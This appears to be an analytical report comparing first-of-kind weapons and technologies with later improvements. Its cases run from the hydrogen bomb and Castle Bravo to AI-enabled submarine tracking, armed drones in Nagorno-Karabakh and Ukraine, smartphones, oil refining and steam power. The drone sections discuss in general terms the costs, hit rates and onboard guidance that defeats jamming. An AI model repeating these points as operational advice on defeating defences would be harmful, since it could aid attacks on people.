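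The government rejected the committee's advice. After a design breakthrough in 1951 showed that the weapon would work, Oppenheimer changed his mind, largely because he thought the Soviet Union was bound to build one, according to Milestone Documents' *General Advisory Committee Report on the Building of the H-Bomb*. York, who worked on American hydrogen bomb tests, later judged that the committee had been basically right to oppose the programme.

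Churchill had a strategic reason for seeing a gulf between the atomic and hydrogen bombs. Crowded countries such as Britain were already hopelessly exposed to atomic bombs, while the Soviet Union could feel fairly safe because its people were spread over an enormous territory. Hydrogen bombs removed that protection because they destroyed far more land, and the wind could carry their radioactive fallout further still. He thought even twenty or so could devastate wide regions. Soviet leaders would therefore have as much to fear from a war as the British did.

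Churchill was asking Parliament to approve a policy that included building a British hydrogen bomb, so he had reason to stress its importance. His argument about geography is still good, and it explains how an increase in size can change what a weapon is for. But by his own account the change was not complete in 1955, when he believed only the United States could deliver a full-scale attack with hydrogen bombs. He expected the Soviet Union to need another three or four years.

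### Castle Bravo

A year before Churchill's speech, the United States set off a hydrogen device called Bravo at Bikini Atoll in the Marshall Islands. The 1952 device had used liquid fuel that needed refrigeration, which made it useless as a weapon. Bravo used a dry fuel, a compound of lithium and deuterium. Brookings' *Castle Bravo* and Los Alamos National Laboratory's *66 years ago* report that its designers expected a yield of between five and seven megatons. It released 15 megatons because they had underestimated how much the lithium would contribute.

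Fallout spread over about 7,000 square miles. It reached the crew of a Japanese fishing boat and several inhabited atolls, where about 665 islanders received excessive doses of radiation. Los Alamos says the public outcry contributed to the 1963 treaty that banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, underwater and in space.

Bravo is a good example of a follow-on design that was more dangerous than its builders expected. It improved on a device that already worked, and the error came from the new part. However, *Castle Bravo* (Kunkle and Ristvet, 2013) cites a message sent eleven days before the test in which the designers gave 15 megatons as an upper limit. They didn't expect that yield, but they wanted safety plans to allow for it. The head of the scientific group had already told aircraft to keep a distance based on an even larger yield, which may have saved their crews. The usual story,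 in which an unexpectedly large explosion poisoned the islands, is therefore too simple.

Kunkle and Ristvet also conclude that fallout would have reached the atolls even if Bravo had produced only its expected yield. A seven-megaton test later in the series produced a cloud nearly as high and wide as Bravo's. They reject the official explanation that the wind changed, since the forecasts were close to correct. Material from the upper part of the cloud reached the nearest atolls within hours, though planners had thought any fallout heading there would take too long to arrive. Kunkle worked for the laboratory that designed the device and Ristvet for a Pentagon agency, so both had some interest in a more favorable account, but the cloud measurements support their conclusion. The planners' worst mistake was therefore misjudging the effects of a bomb this large, and any hydrogen bomb of several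 megatons might have exposed it.

### Was the hydrogen bomb itself a first?

Whether the hydrogen bomb was a first-of-kind capability depends, as with the atomic bomb, on how the outcome is described. It was the first single bomb that could destroy hundreds of square miles, but the atomic stockpile of 1949 could have destroyed as much land with enough aircraft. If the atomic bomb counts as a first because one aircraft could do damage that had required hundreds, the hydrogen bomb counts as a first for the same reason.

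Some outcomes were new however they are described. No earlier weapon could kill a quarter or more of a city's people in a single surprise attack by one aircraft, and no fleet of bombers could have spread dangerous fallout over 7,000 square miles in a day. The atomic bomb is the clearer case of a first-of-kind capability because it drew on a new source of energy for weapons. Every hydrogen bomb contains an atomic bomb and does much of its damage in the same ways, by blast and heat.

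If both bombs were firsts, the hydrogen bomb is no longer a counterexample to the claim that firsts have historically mattered more for risk than later improvements. But the claim then becomes less useful for deciding what to watch, because the hydrogen bomb grew out of work on an existing weapon. An observer who had stopped paying attention to nuclear weapons after 1945 would have missed it.

### Mutual vulnerability

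Many strategists think neither bomb was decisive by itself. In his 1989 book *The Meaning of the Nuclear Revolution*, the political scientist Robert Jervis attributed the revolution to mutual vulnerability, in which each side can destroy the other no matter who strikes first. A state in that position can't win a major war in any useful sense, however many weapons it has.

Mutual vulnerability depends on a second-strike capability, the ability to absorb a nuclear attack and still retaliate with devastating force. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, former White House official Nikita Lalwani and the Carnegie Endowment's Sam Winter-Levy explain that states protect this capability by putting missiles in hardened silos, on moving trucks and in submarines. Submarines are the hardest to find because the ocean is vast and noisy, seawater blocks radar, and modern submarines are so quiet that they sometimes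 collide with one another.

None of this existed in 1945. The United States sent its first submarine armed with nuclear ballistic missiles on patrol in 1960, fifteen years after the first bomb. By then the Soviet Union also had hydrogen bombs and long-range missiles. On Jervis's view, the great strategic change therefore came from several developments together. Some were firsts, some were improvements that made warheads small and missiles reliable, and one was diffusion, because vulnerability is mutual only when both sides have the weapon.

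The later history of the American stockpile fits this view. According to the NNSA, the agency that maintains the weapons, the stockpile fell by 88% from its peak of 31,255 warheads in 1967 to 3,748 in September 2023. This cut did not transform the country's position, because the remaining warheads could still destroy any attacker, which suggests that the number of warheads was not what mattered most.

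Improvements can also undo mutual vulnerability. The political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press argued in 2017 that decades of gradual gains in missile accuracy and remote sensing had made nuclear forces much easier to destroy. Under the cube-root rule, a missile that lands ten times closer to a silo can do the same damage with a thousandth of the yield. Better guidance can therefore make a weapon far more effective against silos, as the hydrogen bomb did against cities. *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) draws on Lieber and Press's work to suggest that very small warheads could now destroy a rival's missiles while killing tens of thousands of people rather than millions, which might make leaders less reluctant to use them.

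Such erosion has happened before at sea. Winter-Levy says that from the 1960s to the 1980s the US Navy was often good at tracking Soviet submarines, which were noisier than American ones and had to pass through narrow waters to reach the open ocean. Without anyone announcing a new kind of weapon, better listening had made part of the Soviet deterrent less safe, though not enough to tempt the United States to attack.

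The political scientist John Mueller doubts that nuclear weapons mattered nearly as much as these writers suppose. In a 1988 article, he argued that the memory of the Second World War, and both superpowers being fairly content with its results, would have been enough to prevent another world war. He compared nuclear and conventional war to jumping from a fiftieth-floor and a fifth-floor window. The higher jump is more frightening to think about, but people who enjoy life will avoid both. If Mueller is right, the atomic and hydrogen bombs changed how destructive a great war would be much more than how likely one was.

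His argument is hard to test because the great powers have had nuclear weapons for nearly the whole period of peace he wants to explain. The events of 1914 and 1939 also count against it, since governments that remembered or could imagine terrible wars started them anyway. Still, the argument is a useful reminder that a spectacular new weapon did not necessarily cause whatever happened after it appeared.

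### Could AI find the submarines?

*AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), a paper from OpenAI, extends the argument over accuracy and sensing to AI. In its scenario, by 2030 AI makes undersea sensing advance ten times faster. By 2040, the field would have made a century of progress at the old rate, while navies would still be putting into service submarines whose designs assumed slower progress. The paper presents this as an illustration, not a forecast. It mentions research on materials that could make magnetic sensors more practical at sea, but reports no confirmed breakthrough.

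Pimpale goes further and argues that a country with a large lead in AI might be able to disarm a nuclear rival by the mid-2030s. Satellites with radar and lasers would look for submarines, underwater drones would follow them, and thousands of interceptors in orbit would stop any missiles that survived. Pimpale sees cost as the main obstacle and expects AI to cut the cost of designing and making military hardware about tenfold.

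This looks optimistic given his own figures. At two launch companies he examines, research and administration account for roughly half to two-thirds of spending. If AI did all of that work for free, total costs would fall by a factor of two or three, so a tenfold cut would also require much cheaper production. Pimpale replies that components are expensive largely because of the engineering and testing behind them, which may be true of some. But in his example of how AI could reverse the economics of missile defence, the cost of an interceptor falls a hundredfold, from $10 million to $100,000. A tenfold drop would only bring it down to $1 million, the cost of the missile it has to stop.

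Lalwani and Winter-Levy are more sceptical. They accept that AI could combine faint signals from many sensors, but argue that a defender could jam the sensors, plant decoys or play submarine recordings underwater. They cite Tom Stefanick, who expects ballistic missile submarines to remain reliable for at least another twenty years. They are less sure about what would happen if AI advanced so fast that a lagging country had no time to respond.

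The attacker also has to destroy every submarine, because a single survivor could carry as many as 200 warheads. As with the ten-step tasks, an attacker with an independent 90% chance of destroying each of ten submarines has only a 35% chance of destroying them all. Steady progress in tracking could therefore look unimportant for years and then quickly threaten the whole force.

How quickly a country gains such an ability would affect what its rivals do before anyone has it. Pruet and colleagues argue that a country falling behind has little reason to attack if its rival's gains come gradually, because it can tolerate them, but has a stronger reason to strike first if it expects a sudden and decisive gain. Pimpale likewise expects countries to build more weapons and put them on higher alert as soon as they believe their deterrent is in danger, whether or not the technology works.

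Even a leader who thought the technology worked would have to trust it enough to act on it. Lalwani asks whether a president would accept an AI system's assurance that it had located every one of China's nuclear weapons. A navy can practise following one submarine, but it can't fully test a plan to destroy all of an enemy's submarines at once without carrying out the attack.

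## Armed drones

An armed drone is an aircraft with no crew on board that carries a weapon or is itself the weapon. Unlike the atomic bomb, armed drones have no agreed starting date. Possible dates include 1944, the 1980s and 2001.

### Three candidates for the first

In the autumn of 1944, the US Navy sent TDR-1 drones against Japanese ships and gun positions in the South Pacific. The TDR-1 was a simple propeller aeroplane that had a television camera in its nose and could carry a 2,000-pound bomb. A pilot in another aircraft some miles away watched the picture and, in most attacks, steered the drone into its target. The Navy used up about 50 drones, and about 31 hit. By then it had cancelled the programme, because the drones had technical problems and ordinary bombers were working well enough against Japan.

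During its war with Iraq in the 1980s, Iran reportedly fitted small reconnaissance drones with unguided anti-tank rockets. Operators flew the drones by radio over short distances. An unguided rocket fired from a small moving aircraft is unlikely to hit its target, and Iran seems to have got more use from the drones' photographs.

The American Predator began as an unarmed spy plane in the 1990s. In February 2001, a test crew fired a Hellfire, a laser-guided anti-tank missile, from a Predator, and that October the United States used the armed version in Afghanistan. A Predator could stay in the air for about 24 hours, and a satellite link let its crew fly it from another continent.

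If the outcome is hitting a target by remote control with no crew near it, the TDR-1 came close in 1944, although it needed a crewed aircraft within a few miles. It also couldn't wait for a target, and Iran's drones could watch but barely strike. The Predator was the first to both watch and strike well, so it has the best claim to be a first-of-kind capability, though that capability is narrower than "armed drone" suggests.

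### What the Predator changed

In August 1998, the United States fired cruise missiles at camps in Afghanistan where it hoped to find Osama bin Laden. Such missiles took hours to prepare and deliver, and he survived. In the autumn of 2000, an unarmed Predator drone filmed a tall man in white robes whom analysts took to be bin Laden, but the United States had no weapon nearby to strike him with. Arming the Predator with Hellfire missiles cut the delay between seeing a target and striking it to minutes or less.

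Crewed gunships could already circle over a target and fire immediately, but their crews were at risk and got tired. Drones removed the risk to the pilot and let operators on the ground work in shifts, so the United States could hunt individuals for years in countries where it had few or no troops. *Why Drones Have Not Revolutionized War* (Calcara, Gilli and colleagues, 2022) quotes the political scientist Amy Zegart's view that having so little to lose makes it politically feasible for states to "keep shooting forever". Drones therefore brought a strategic change, mostly in what a powerful state can do to people who cannot shoot back.

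The Predator made much less difference in conflicts between well-defended states. It was slow and easy to see on radar, and it depended on a radio link. In December 2002, an Iraqi fighter shot one down, even though Iraq's air force was by then much weaker than it had been.

### Nagorno-Karabakh

In September 2020, Azerbaijan attacked Armenian forces in the disputed region of Nagorno-Karabakh and won in 44 days. Its best-known weapon was the Turkish Bayraktar TB2, a propeller drone that carries small guided bombs. Early in the war, Azerbaijan's drones destroyed around 60 air defence systems, and Armenia shot down only two TB2s. Many commentators called this a revolution in warfare.

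Calcara and colleagues deny that drones have revolutionised war. They examine three claims: that drones favour the attacker because they slip past air defences, that they help weak countries against strong ones, and that they make close combat unnecessary. They argue instead that air warfare has been a contest between hiders and finders since the 1960s, when missiles and sensors became good enough to destroy almost any aircraft they could detect. In their view, drones also have to hide, and they succeed when their owner is better at this contest than the enemy.

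Azerbaijan was much better at using drones. It turned old Antonov An-2 light aircraft into remotely piloted decoys. When Armenia switched on its radars to track the decoys, it revealed the radars' positions, and Azerbaijan struck them. Many of Armenia's missile systems dated from the 1960s and 1970s, and some could not track small targets at all. Defenders with better equipment had shot down some of the same types of drone in Libya and Syria. Azerbaijan's drones did worse once Armenia fielded newer jammers and missiles, but that was too late to change the result.

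The war also gave little support to the idea that drones are a weapon of the weak. Azerbaijan and Armenia had spent about the same on defence in 2000, but by 2020 Azerbaijan was spending $2.2 billion and Armenia $638 million. Azerbaijan also had Turkish equipment and expertise. The decisive battle, for the city of Shusha, was an infantry fight. About 400 Azerbaijani special forces walked for five days through forests and ravines to reach the city, then fought in the streets in fog that kept the drones away.

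This account convincingly explains why Azerbaijan won, but it is a less convincing reason to play down the drones. Many countries have air defences more like Armenia's than Russia's, and a weapon that works only against poor defences is still a serious problem for them. In this report's terms, though, the TB2 was mainly a case of diffusion, because it let a medium-sized state do to another state's army some of what the United States had been doing to insurgents since 2001.

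### Prices and numbers in Ukraine

The drones that dominate the war in Ukraine are much smaller. A first-person-view (FPV) drone is usually a quadcopter that its pilot steers using live video from its camera, often straight into the target. Both armies began using them in large numbers in 2023. The prices below are approximate and not adjusted for inflation.

| Drone | Price each | What it does |
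|---|---|---|
| Predator | $4 million | Watches for about a day, fires guided missiles, returns |
| Bayraktar TB2 | $5 million | Watches for about a day, drops guided bombs, returns |
| Shahed-136 | $35,000 | Flies more than 900 miles to a fixed target and explodes |
| FPV drone | $400 | Flies for minutes and explodes |

An FPV drone costs $400, according to Chiu's *Ukraine Kills Russia’s $19M Mi-28 Helicopter With $400 FPV Drone* (2026), and the price of one Predator would buy 10,000 of them. But an FPV drone is closer to a very cheap guided missile than to a Predator, since it can't loiter for a day or cross a country.

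Ukraine built nearly two million drones in 2024. *Pentagon Admits US Is Far Behind Ukraine in Drone Production* (Zakharchenko, 2026) puts its 2026 output at six to seven million FPV drones, while Yehor Firsov, a soldier and former member of parliament, told RBC-Ukraine in November that it would be eight or nine million. Russia plans to build 7.3 million. *Ukraine's drone production jumps 370% in 2026, says defense ministry* (Powers, 2026) reports that the ministry's purchasing agency had received about 3.7 times as many drones as in the same part of 2025, which is a rise of 270%, not the 370% in the headline.

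Drones now cause most of the casualties. Rushton (2026) reports in *302,000 Russian soldiers killed or wounded by Ukrainian drones since January* that the Ukrainian General Staff counted 46,230 Russian soldiers killed or irrecoverably wounded in September, about 70% of them (32,739) by drones. The ministry says it confirms each drone hit on video, but the numbers still come from one side of the war. Units also have a reason to claim as many hits as they can, because they earn points for confirmed hits and can exchange them for equipment. Thomas reports in *Drones accounting for over 95% of strikes* (2026) that Mykhailo Fedorov, a former defence minister, puts drones' share at 95%, but he is counting strikes, not all of which cause casualties.

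If Ukraine builds six to nine million FPV drones this year and uses them as fast as it builds them, it uses roughly 15 to 23 for each Russian casualty from drones. Many of the others hit vehicles or buildings, and many hit nothing. At $400 each, the drones cost about $6,000 to $9,000 per casualty. An army can afford that failure rate only because the drones are so cheap.

Over longer distances, Russia mostly uses the Iranian-designed Shahed, which it builds under the name Geran. Ukrainian military intelligence told NV that Russia makes about 10,000 long-range drones a month, including reconnaissance drones and decoys made of plywood and foam (*Russia's missile stockpile steady at pre-autumn levels despite wave of strikes*). About 4,000 of them have jet engines. Russia turned to jets in the summer of 2026 because Ukrainian teams with machine guns and searchlights had become good at shooting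 down the slower propeller versions.

According to Myronyshena's *Russia could launch 6,500 jet-powered Shahed-type drones at Ukraine in November* (2026), Ukraine intercepted about 55% of the 2,730 jet drones that Russia launched in September, so about 1,230 got through. If Russia did launch 6,500 in November, as Ukraine's prime minister expected, Ukraine would have had to intercept 81% of them to let no more through than in September. Ukraine attacks on a similar scale. Russia said it shot down 1,336 Ukrainian drones in one night in mid-November. In August, Militarnyi's *Ukraine Plans to Launch 1,000 Long-Range Drones Per Day Against Russia* (2026) put Ukrainian output at about 300 a day. At that rate, even the drones Russia says it shot down would take more than four days to produce.

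Russia and Ukraine's long-range drones were not a first-of-kind capability. Germany launched about 10,000 jet-powered V-1 flying bombs at Britain in 1944 and 1945, and the United States hit individual buildings with cruise missiles in 1991. Russia and Ukraine made precise long-range strikes cheap enough to carry out every night.

### Guidance on board

Jamming is the main defence against an FPV drone. If a jammer drowns out the radio link, the pilot can no longer steer. Soldiers protect valuable targets with portable jammers that work within about 200 to 300 metres, so drones often lose contact just before they reach the target.

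Engineers got round this by putting the last stage of guidance on the drone. The pilot marks a target on the screen from perhaps a kilometre away, outside the jammer's range. A small computer then tracks the target through the camera and flies the drone into it without needing a signal. Carnegie AI Safety's *LLM-Powered Drones Could Reverse the "Democratization of Warfare"* prices one such module at $150 to $620.

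CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* reports that autonomous navigation raised the share of strikes that reach their target from around 10–20% to around 70–80%. If so, it lowers the cost per hit even though it makes each drone more expensive. A $400 drone that succeeds 10–20% of the time costs $2,000 to $4,000 per hit. Adding the navigation module raises the drone's price to between $550 and $1,020, but at 70–80% success each hit costs about $700 to $1,500.

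The size of the gain from the module is uncertain. CSIS relied on dozens of interviews with Ukrainian officials and with Ukrainian and American manufacturers, and it doesn't report a trial in which similar pilots attacked similar targets with and without the module. Manufacturers have an interest in reporting a high figure. Skilled pilots already succeed 30–50% of the time by hand, so if the best units got the modules first, part of the gain is due to the pilots. A "success" also means hitting within a reasonable radius, which may disable a tank without destroying it. CSIS summarises the gain as three to four times, although its own percentages imply anything from 3.5 to eight times. An improvement of some size is still easy to believe, because the mechanism is clear and operators say they now need one or two drones per target instead of eight or nine.

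Self-guidance isn't a first either. The American Javelin missile has steered itself to a target chosen by a soldier since the 1990s, but each one costs well over $100,000. (The TDR-1 pilots of 1944, for that matter, hit with about 60% of their drones, though nobody was jamming them as Russia does.)

Armies have been slow to automate drones further. The 10,000 AI-enhanced drones that Ukraine began buying in 2024 were about 0.5% of that year's production. Fitting a module to a new drone design can take weeks of manual adjustment, and cheap chips can run only small models. Bad weather, camouflage and decoys cause errors in the software, so engineers have to keep retraining it. Ukrainian commanders also want a person to approve each attack. In December 2024, Ukraine attacked Russian positions near Lyptsi with dozens of ground robots and FPV drones and no infantry, but people steered all the machines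 remotely. CSIS found no fully autonomous weapons on the battlefield, and only small experiments with self-coordinating swarms.

Carnegie AI Safety expects the next advance in armed drones to favour powerful countries. A drone run by a large language model could plan a whole mission, but it would need a constant supply of data from satellites and aircraft, which the United States and China have and most countries lack. The point about data is sensible, but such drones are still hypothetical.

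### Has the war answered Calcara?

The political scientist Michael Horowitz has the best-known rival view. In War on the Rocks in December 2024, he and Joshua Schwartz argued that the world had entered an age of "precise mass", in which cheap uncrewed weapons are both numerous and accurate. For most of the twentieth century, armies had to choose between many inaccurate weapons and a few accurate ones. Horowitz and Schwartz point to the Houthis, a militant group in Yemen, who used Iranian drone technology against ships in the Red Sea and cost shipping companies and the US Navy billions of dollars.

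Much of the disagreement arises because the two sides mean different drones. A footnote in Calcara and colleagues' article limits it to large, medium-altitude drones such as the TB2, and evidence from the war supports its argument about those. Ukraine's TB2s were effective for a few months in 2022, then largely vanished from the front as Russian air defences recovered. But the article's title refers to drones in general, and so does its advice that governments be cautious about radical changes to their forces. An army that had followed that advice on small drones would be at a serious disadvantage today.

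Their first claim, that drones do not favour the attacker, has held up well even for small drones. Cheap drones have made it harder for both sides to advance on land. Rushton reports a "kill zone" 20 kilometres deep in which tanks are now rarely seen, and Firsov says Russian assault groups have shrunk from 30–50 men to 2–4. The contest between hiders and finders also continues. Russia moved to jets in response to better interception, and Ukraine now has interceptor drones that cost less than $2,000 each.

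The second claim, that drones do not help the weak, has proved the least accurate. The Houthis have threatened the US Navy with drones, which they could not have done with an air force. Ukraine is a less clear example, because it has a large arms industry and billions of euros from the European Union, and its stronger enemy also builds millions of drones.

Close combat has become less common but has not disappeared. Livingstone (2026), in *'We don't have infantry'*, describes a Ukrainian front line increasingly held by machines, but Firsov points out that Russia can still take ground only by sending infantry. Pettyjohn (2024), in *Drones are Transforming the Battlefield in Ukraine But in an Evolutionary Fashion*, concluded that drones would not decide who won. Nearly three years later they still haven't, but a change can be strategic even if it falls well short of deciding a war. Every army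 near a front line now has to defend against weapons that cost less than a soldier's rifle.

### A first or a build-up?

The armed Predator was a first-of-kind capability, and it changed how the United States could target individuals in weakly defended places. The larger change was in how armies fight one another, and it came more than twenty years later because drones had become cheaper and more numerous. In between, the TB2 mostly spread an existing capability to new owners. Drones are therefore evidence against the historical claim that strategic change clusters around first-of-kind capabilities.

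A defender of that claim could answer that the 20-kilometre kill zone is itself a first, because no army had ever been able to strike almost anything that moved across such a wide strip, day after day. Cost supports this answer. Eight million guided missiles at $100,000 each would cost $800 billion, close to the annual defence budget of the United States, so arguably nobody could have afforded such a kill zone before. But no test or first flight marked its arrival, and the FPV drone of 2023 was a hobbyist's racing quadcopter with explosives attached. An inspector would have seen the kill zone coming by tracking the cost per hit and monthly drone production, but not by waiting for a new kind of weapon.

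## Smartphones and the study of invention and improvement

Smartphones, like drones, had their largest effects once they were cheap and numerous, yet many people date the change they brought to January 2007, when Steve Jobs presented Apple's first iPhone. If they are right, smartphones are a civilian example of a first-of-kind capability that mattered more than the improvements before and after it.

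### From the Simon to the App Store

The iPhone was far from the first smartphone. IBM's Simon came thirteen years earlier.

| Product | What was new | What it improved | Early use |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM Simon, 1994 | A phone and a touchscreen pocket computer in one device | Mobile phones, electronic organisers | About 50,000 sold |
| BlackBerry, 1999 | Office email that reached a pocket device as it arrived | Two-way pagers | About 8 million subscribers by early 2007 |
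| iPhone, 2007 | Multi-finger touch control on a mass-market phone | Web browsing, music, video | About 6 million sold of the first model |
| App Store, 2008 | One shop where almost any developer could reach every iPhone owner | Downloading programs to a phone | 10 million downloads in the first weekend |

The Simon could send email and faxes and run extra programs from a plug-in card, but it weighed half a kilogram, cost $899 with a contract and ran out of power after about an hour of calls. The network BellSouth stopped selling it after about six months. The Simon has the best claim to be a first-of-kind capability, but the claim is weak because a traveller with a mobile phone and a laptop could already send email from a car.

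The first iPhone did little that was new. It had no GPS, couldn't run other companies' programs, and had a data connection that was slow even for 2007. LG had begun selling a phone with a similar touchscreen a few weeks before the iPhone went on sale. The App Store also had predecessors, as people in Japan had been downloading small programs to their phones since 2001.

Its rivals' reactions are the best evidence that the iPhone was nevertheless a qualitative step. Google had been developing a phone with a keyboard, much like a BlackBerry, but changed its plans to prioritize a touchscreen. In 2007 Nokia sold about half of the world's smartphones and Apple about 3%. Six years later Nokia agreed to sell its phone business to Microsoft, and nearly every new smartphone looked like an iPhone. Nokia and BlackBerry had spent years improving phones with keys without arriving at this design, so the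 iPhone is hard to treat as just one more improvement.

On the other reading, smartphones spread when several things had become good enough at once. Suppose people buy a smartphone only if they find the screen easy to use, the connection fast enough, the price acceptable and the programs worth having. If each condition holds for half of the population, independently of the others, 6% will buy one. If each holds for 90%, 66% will, which is about ten times as many buyers even though each condition has become less than twice as common.

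Sales fit this account better. The 2008 iPhone added faster data, GPS and the App Store, and cost $199 in American shops, half the price of its predecessor. (The monthly plan was more expensive, so buyers paid slightly more over two years.) Google's Android software, which phone makers could use for free, then brought smartphones to people who could not afford an iPhone. By 2014 manufacturers were selling more than a billion smartphones a year. Apple's design probably sped up this growth, but it made existing abilities easier to use rather than creating a new one. Someone looking only for first-of-kind capabilities would have had more reason to study the Simon than the iPhone.

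Most yearly upgrades since then have had modest social effects. Phones gained sharper cameras, fingerprint readers and faster chips, and many owners waited longer to replace theirs. But the effect of an improvement depends on who gets it. In September 2016 the Indian network Jio began offering mobile data free, and later very cheaply, and it signed up 100 million customers in under six months. Many of them could use the internet regularly for the first time, which was a bigger change than that year's new models made for a Londoner who already had a good phone.

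### Refineries, rayon and paper mills

Economic historians have tried to measure the gains from inventions and improvements separately. In *Invention and Innovation in the Petroleum Refining Industry*, Enos (1962) studied cracking, which splits the large molecules in heavy oil into smaller ones that cars can burn. He divided the history of each cracking process into an alpha phase, from the invention to the first commercial plant, and a beta phase of improvement. In the beta phase, companies built larger plants, borrowed advances from other industries and got better at running the process.

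Enos then compared the labour, fuel, raw material and capital that four successive processes needed to make enough petrol for 100,000 ton-miles of transport. These are the hours of labour:

| Process | First commercial plant | After improvement |
|---|---|---|
| Burton | 56.0 (1913) | 9.1 (1922) |
| Tube and Tank | 12.3 (1922) | 4.4 (1938) |
| Houdry | 4.7 (1938) | not available |
| Fluid | 0.8 (1942) | 0.4 (1955) |

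Improving the Burton process cut its labour by 84%. The process had to stop every day or so for cleaning. The first Tube and Tank plant ran continuously but needed more labour than the improved Burton process. It was still worth building because it needed less fuel and about a third less capital. Enos concluded that, across all the inputs, companies seemed to save more by improving a process than by replacing it.

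The Fluid process is an exception. Its first plant needed 83% less labour than the first Houdry plant, although some of that gain may come from improvements in the Houdry process between 1938 and 1942, for which Enos had no figures. The way Enos divides the credit is also a problem, because he compares a new process at its worst with an old one at its best, and attributes everything the new process later achieves to improvement. According to *Evaluation of Improvements in Petroleum Refining Technology*, the Fluid process was no more profitable than its rivals in 1942, and a stream of improvements over the next fifty years realised its potential. Those improvements could not have happened without the invention of the process.

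Later work on the same industry supports Enos's main finding. *Managing process innovation through incremental improvements* (1994) found that the returns from improving new refining processes had a higher present value than the returns from the processes themselves.

*The Sources of Increased Efficiency* (Hollander, 1965) draws on unusually good data from the chemical company DuPont, which provided detailed costs and much of its investment data for several rayon plants over thirty years. Hollander estimated how much technical change and larger-scale production each reduced costs, and found that technical change accounted for a very high proportion of the reduction. Bogers (2009), in *The Sources of Process Innovation in User Firms*, reports that Hollander traced about 80% of the cost reductions to minor technical changes.

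Hollander was likely to get this result because DuPont's plants already made rayon, and thirty years of a working process will include many improvements and few new inventions. The 80% figure is good evidence about how mature industries cut costs, but it doesn't measure how much the invention of rayon was worth.

Small changes can also be hard for outsiders to see. For *Informal Thinkering*, Tremblay (1998) spent five to ten days at each of nine paper mills in Canada and India, interviewing staff and collecting five to seven years of records. Large, occasional investments explained little of the difference in productivity growth between the mills. Ongoing series of small investments explained much more, as did changes the mills never recorded as capital spending. Nine mills are a small sample, and many of the small investments followed from the large ones. Still, a regulator who relied on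 announcements of new equipment would have missed much of what made the better mills productive.

Enos also measured how long inventions take to reach the market. In cracking, the average gap between an invention and its first commercial use was 11 years. For 35 other products it was 13.6 years, ranging from one year for the refrigerant Freon to 79 for the fluorescent lamp. Enos chose these products because their dates were easy to find, and all of them eventually succeeded, so the average may not hold for inventions in general. But someone who noticed an invention when it was made would often have had a decade to prepare before it went on sale.

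### Steam power

James Watt patented his improved steam engine in 1769. To find out when steam made Britain richer, Crafts (2003), in *Steam as a General Purpose Technology*, used growth accounting, which divides growth in output per worker among its sources:

steam's contribution = (steam's share of national income × growth in steam power per worker) + yearly saving from cheaper steam as a share of GDP

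Between 1870 and 1910, for example, income from stationary engines was 2.2% of national income, and their horsepower per worker grew by 3.9% a year. Multiplying the two gives about 0.09 percentage points of growth a year. The yearly cost of one horsepower fell from £7.9 to £4.0 in constant prices, which saved £37.7 million across 9.66 million horsepower, or 1.84% of GDP. Spread over forty years, that saving adds about 0.05 percentage points of growth a year. The table shows the same calculation for each period, with railways added.

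| Period | Stationary engines | Railways | Total, percentage points a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1760–1800 | 0.01 | – | 0.01 |
| 1800–1830 | 0.02 | – | 0.02 |
| 1830–1850 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| 1850–1870 | 0.12 | 0.26 | 0.38 |
| 1870–1910 | 0.14 | 0.07 | 0.21 |

Steam raised output per worker by less than 1% in total over the thirty years to 1830, and by about 8% over the twenty years from 1850. Crafts puts the delay after Watt's engine at about 80 years, and a later version, *Steam as a general purpose technology* (Crafts, 2004), puts the peak about a hundred years after Watt's engine. Watt had improved on Thomas Newcomen's engine, which had been pumping water out of mines since about 1712, so the delay after the first practical steam engine was even longer.

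Steam spread slowly because water power was often cheaper. In 1830, water wheels still supplied as much power in Britain as steam engines. Watt's engines worked at low pressure and used about 12.5 pounds of coal for work that a high-pressure engine of the mid-nineteenth century could do with five. High-pressure engines needed stronger boilers and did not start to become profitable in textile mills until the 1840s.

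This method leaves out knock-on effects, such as factories gathering in cities once they no longer needed a river. Crafts thinks these effects were probably larger after 1850, so including them would probably strengthen the conclusion that steam's main effect came late. The method also doesn't show how fast Britain would have grown without steam, because people would have invested in something else.

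Railways complicate the lesson. They were the first way to carry people overland faster than a horse could, and decades of improvement to the steam engine had made them possible. They provided four-fifths of steam's contribution between 1830 and 1850 and about two-thirds of it over the next twenty years.

Economists call steam, electricity and computing general-purpose technologies. Crafts quotes a definition under which such a technology begins with much room for improvement and ends up with many uses. Any technology that meets this definition therefore takes some time to develop. An invention that worked well at once and had only one use would not qualify, so the slow rise of steam doesn't show that all important inventions take decades to matter.

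### Why inventions and improvements need each other

In his 1990 book *The Lever of Riches*, the economic historian Joel Mokyr distinguished macroinventions, which are radically new ideas without clear precedent, from microinventions, which are small steps that make an existing technique cheaper, more durable or better suited to its purpose. Mokyr classified inventions by how new they were rather than by their economic effect, which avoids mistaking something for a breakthrough only because it later proved important. The hot-air balloon of 1783 was radically new, since it let people fly, but it made little difference to the economy.

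Mokyr thought that microinventions account for most productivity gains, as Enos and Hollander found. But he argued that they bring diminishing returns, because there is only so much anyone can do to improve a water wheel or a sailing ship. A macroinvention provides something new to improve, though the first version is usually too crude or expensive to be of much use until engineers improve it.

If Mokyr is right, asking what share of progress came from inventions makes little sense, a little like asking what share of a rectangle's area comes from its width. We can still ask how much one more invention or improvement would add at a given time. In 1775, for example, a better steam engine was worth a great deal to a mine owner, while an entirely different engine might have been worth nothing for fifty years.

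### Do great powers rise by inventing or by adopting?

Many scholars of international politics have held that a country rises by dominating the newest industries. On this leading-sector view, the first country to master cotton spinning, steel or electronics earns exceptional profits until others catch up, and uses those profits to build economic and military power. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) that the largest gains instead go to the country that spreads a general-purpose technology through its whole economy. This takes decades and depends on training large numbers of ordinary engineers.

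Ding's three main cases are the industrial revolutions. In the first, he argues, Britain pulled ahead because its many skilled mechanics used machinery in a wide range of trades. In the second, Germany led in chemicals, but the United States became the leading economic power by spreading machine tools and interchangeable parts through its factories. In the third, in the late twentieth century, Japan led in memory chips and consumer electronics, and many Americans expected it to overtake the United States. It never did, Ding argues, because American companies used computers across far more of the economy.

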